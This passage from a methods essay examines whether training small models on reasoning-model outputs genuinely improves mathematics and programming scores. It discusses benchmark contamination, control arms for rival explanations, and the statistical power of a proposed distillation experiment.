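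A student can gain from contamination through its teacher even if its own training data contain no test problems. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and then trained a very small student on the teacher's probabilities for a separate set of questions, about medicine. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA, while the same model trained normally on other questions scored 25.8%, about the level of guessing.

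*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. After training on general responses written by a contaminated teacher, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA. A clean teacher's responses produced no gain. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the student gained 3.5 points from the contaminated teacher and 2.0 from the clean one. Contamination could therefore account for only 1.5 points, or three of the test's 198 questions, which is well within the error. These experiments show that contamination can leak through a teacher, but not how much it adds when the teacher writes solutions to competition problems.

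The best protection against memorised problems is to test on contests held after the release of every model involved. *MathArena* (2025) compared more than 50 models on recent competitions and found that many scored higher on AIME 2024 than their results on the 2025 exam would suggest, often by 10% to 20%. V3 came out ten months after the 2024 exam, so its score of 39.2% could include some memorised problems. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gains of OpenThinker-7B and s1.1-7B, two of the students that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested. Their base model and their teacher were both released before the 2025 exam, which took place on 6 and 12 February 2025 (*USA*, 2026), and both students gained at least as much on that exam as on the 2024 one. Two stronger students, OpenR1 and OpenThinker2, gained less on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but still gained about 28 and 34 points.

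Whether a benchmark is free of contamination depends on when the student model was trained. AIME 2025 came out after Qwen2.5 but before the Qwen3 models of mid-2025, so its problems could have been in Qwen3's training data. Even a new contest can contain a problem similar to one already online, although in the competitions that *MathArena* examined, these were mostly easy problems that did not affect the overall results.

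### Rival explanations and their controls

A gain that passes these checks must come from the training, but not necessarily from the reasoning model's way of working. A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways, and each difference needs its own control.

| Rival explanation | How it could raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The new questions are harder or closer to the test | Use the same questions for every version |
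| Any strong teacher | The answers are better, whether or not the teacher reasoned at length | Use an equally strong chat model, or the same teacher with thinking off |
| More tokens | The student writes more steps during the test | Compare at equal length or equal token cost |
| Filtering | Removing bad answers would help with any source | Apply the same filter to every source, including the student's own answers |
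| Style | The student learns the expected format and a familiar kind of wording | Keep the style but damage the reasoning, and use a grader that accepts several formats |
| Practice alone | The student gets more training in mathematics and code | Train it on its own attempts at the same questions |

Published studies use some of these controls. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced R1 with a chat model, Li and colleagues shuffled the reasoning steps, and DeepSeek and Mistral trained the same student by reinforcement learning. Each control addresses only some of the possible explanations for a gain. Longer answers may still explain why a student beats one trained on a weaker teacher's answers, and practice may explain why a student beats its untrained version at equal length.

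The number of different questions may matter less than developers expect. Yu and colleagues got almost the same average mathematics scores from 500 questions with 128 sampled answers each as from 16,000 questions with four each, a similar total number of answers. Ai2's experiments with added data suggest that the difficulty and subject of the questions may still matter.

### A full experiment

Suppose a team wants to test whether training on a reasoning model's outputs makes a chat model better at mathematics and programming at the same answer length, and whether the gain comes from the teacher reasoning before it answers. The student should be a model with public training data that was trained to give ordinary short answers and has never had a thinking mode. The teacher should be a reasoning model with visible traces and a switch that turns thinking off.

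The team collects questions that the teacher answers correctly in both modes and removes any that resemble the test problems. It then compares these arms, or versions of the experiment:

| Arm | What the team does | What it would mean if this arm matched the main one |
|---|---|---|
| Main arm | Trains the student on the teacher's reasoning, condensed to the essential steps, and the final answer | – |
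| Thinking off | Trains it on the same teacher's direct answers, with similar lengths | A strong teacher is enough without the thinking |
| Own answers | Samples the student's answers and trains it on the correct ones | Filtering and practice explain the gain |
| Damaged traces | Trains it on the main arm's text with the reasoning steps shuffled | Length, vocabulary or format explains the gain |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the student's correct answers, with a limit on their length | The student did not need a teacher |
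| Majority vote | Takes the most common of several short answers from the untrained student | Extra tokens alone buy the same accuracy |

The fine-tuned arms should have the same number of training tokens. The teacher should condense its own traces, since another model might add its own skill to them. Using only questions that the teacher solves both with and without thinking keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes the hard questions that the teacher can solve only by thinking. A second version of the main arm could include those questions to show how much they add.

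The student will fail some questions, so the own-answers arm will have fewer questions and more answers to each. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that this repetition would not be a serious handicap. For reinforcement learning, the team should record the total computation and compare it with the main arm's, which should include the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs.

The majority vote needs to use as many tokens as the main arm's answers. If the main arm averages 900 tokens per problem and the untrained student averages 300, the student gets three votes. If the student solves a problem 90% of the time, at least two of its three answers are correct 97% of the time. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, this falls to 22%, so voting helps most on problems that the student usually solves. Programs have no single final answer to count, but the team can run them on generated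 inputs and group the programs that give the same outputs.

The test needs enough problems to detect differences between the arms. With five comparisons against the main arm, a cautious team would lower the false-alarm threshold for each from 5% to 1%. About 350 problems per subject, with 16 answers to each and five training runs per arm, would give a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. This assumes the same noise as on MATH-500 and the standard deviation of 0.8 points between training runs that Sun and colleagues found in their merging experiment. A difference would then have to exceed 3.7 points to pass the 1% threshold, and the team would detect a true 5-point difference about four times out of five.

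New contests can't supply that many mathematics problems quickly. The AIME has 30 a year, and the February 2026 round of HMMT had 33, according to *USA*. The team could use a larger set of older problems for its main comparison. It could then pool several recent contests to check whether the gain persists on problems that weren't in any model's training data. Programming is easier because LiveCodeBench gives a date for each problem.

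*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses further checks that would suit this experiment. The team first compares two batches of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. It also tests a change known to have an effect, such as training on full traces and allowing long answers, to confirm that the test can detect a real gain. It decides before seeing any results how small a difference counts as equivalence. Otherwise, a team might take a failure to find a difference as proof that two arms perform equally well. With a standard error of 1.4 points, this experiment could show that two arms differ by less than 5 points, but usually not that they differ by less than 2.

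The results would support the claim if the main arm beat all five alternatives in both mathematics and code with the same number of tokens, and kept its lead on the recent contests. Beating the arm trained on damaged traces would be the least informative of these results, because shuffling disrupts more than the order of the reasoning.

If the thinking-off arm came within the range set for equivalence, the team would have to drop the claim that the teacher's thinking matters. Distillation could still be useful, and the teacher's direct answers might depend on its earlier training to reason. If training on the student's own answers or reinforcement learning worked equally well, the student would not need a teacher for this purpose, though distillation might still take less compute than reinforcement learning. If the lead disappeared at equal token counts or on recent contests, the likely explanation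 would be longer answers in the first case and contamination in the second, rather than better short answers.

The thinking-off arm may also reproduce only part of the gain. If the main arm gained 10 points over the untrained student and the thinking-off arm gained 8, a strong teacher without thinking would account for 80% of the gain. The remaining 2 points would be too small for this experiment to distinguish from chance.
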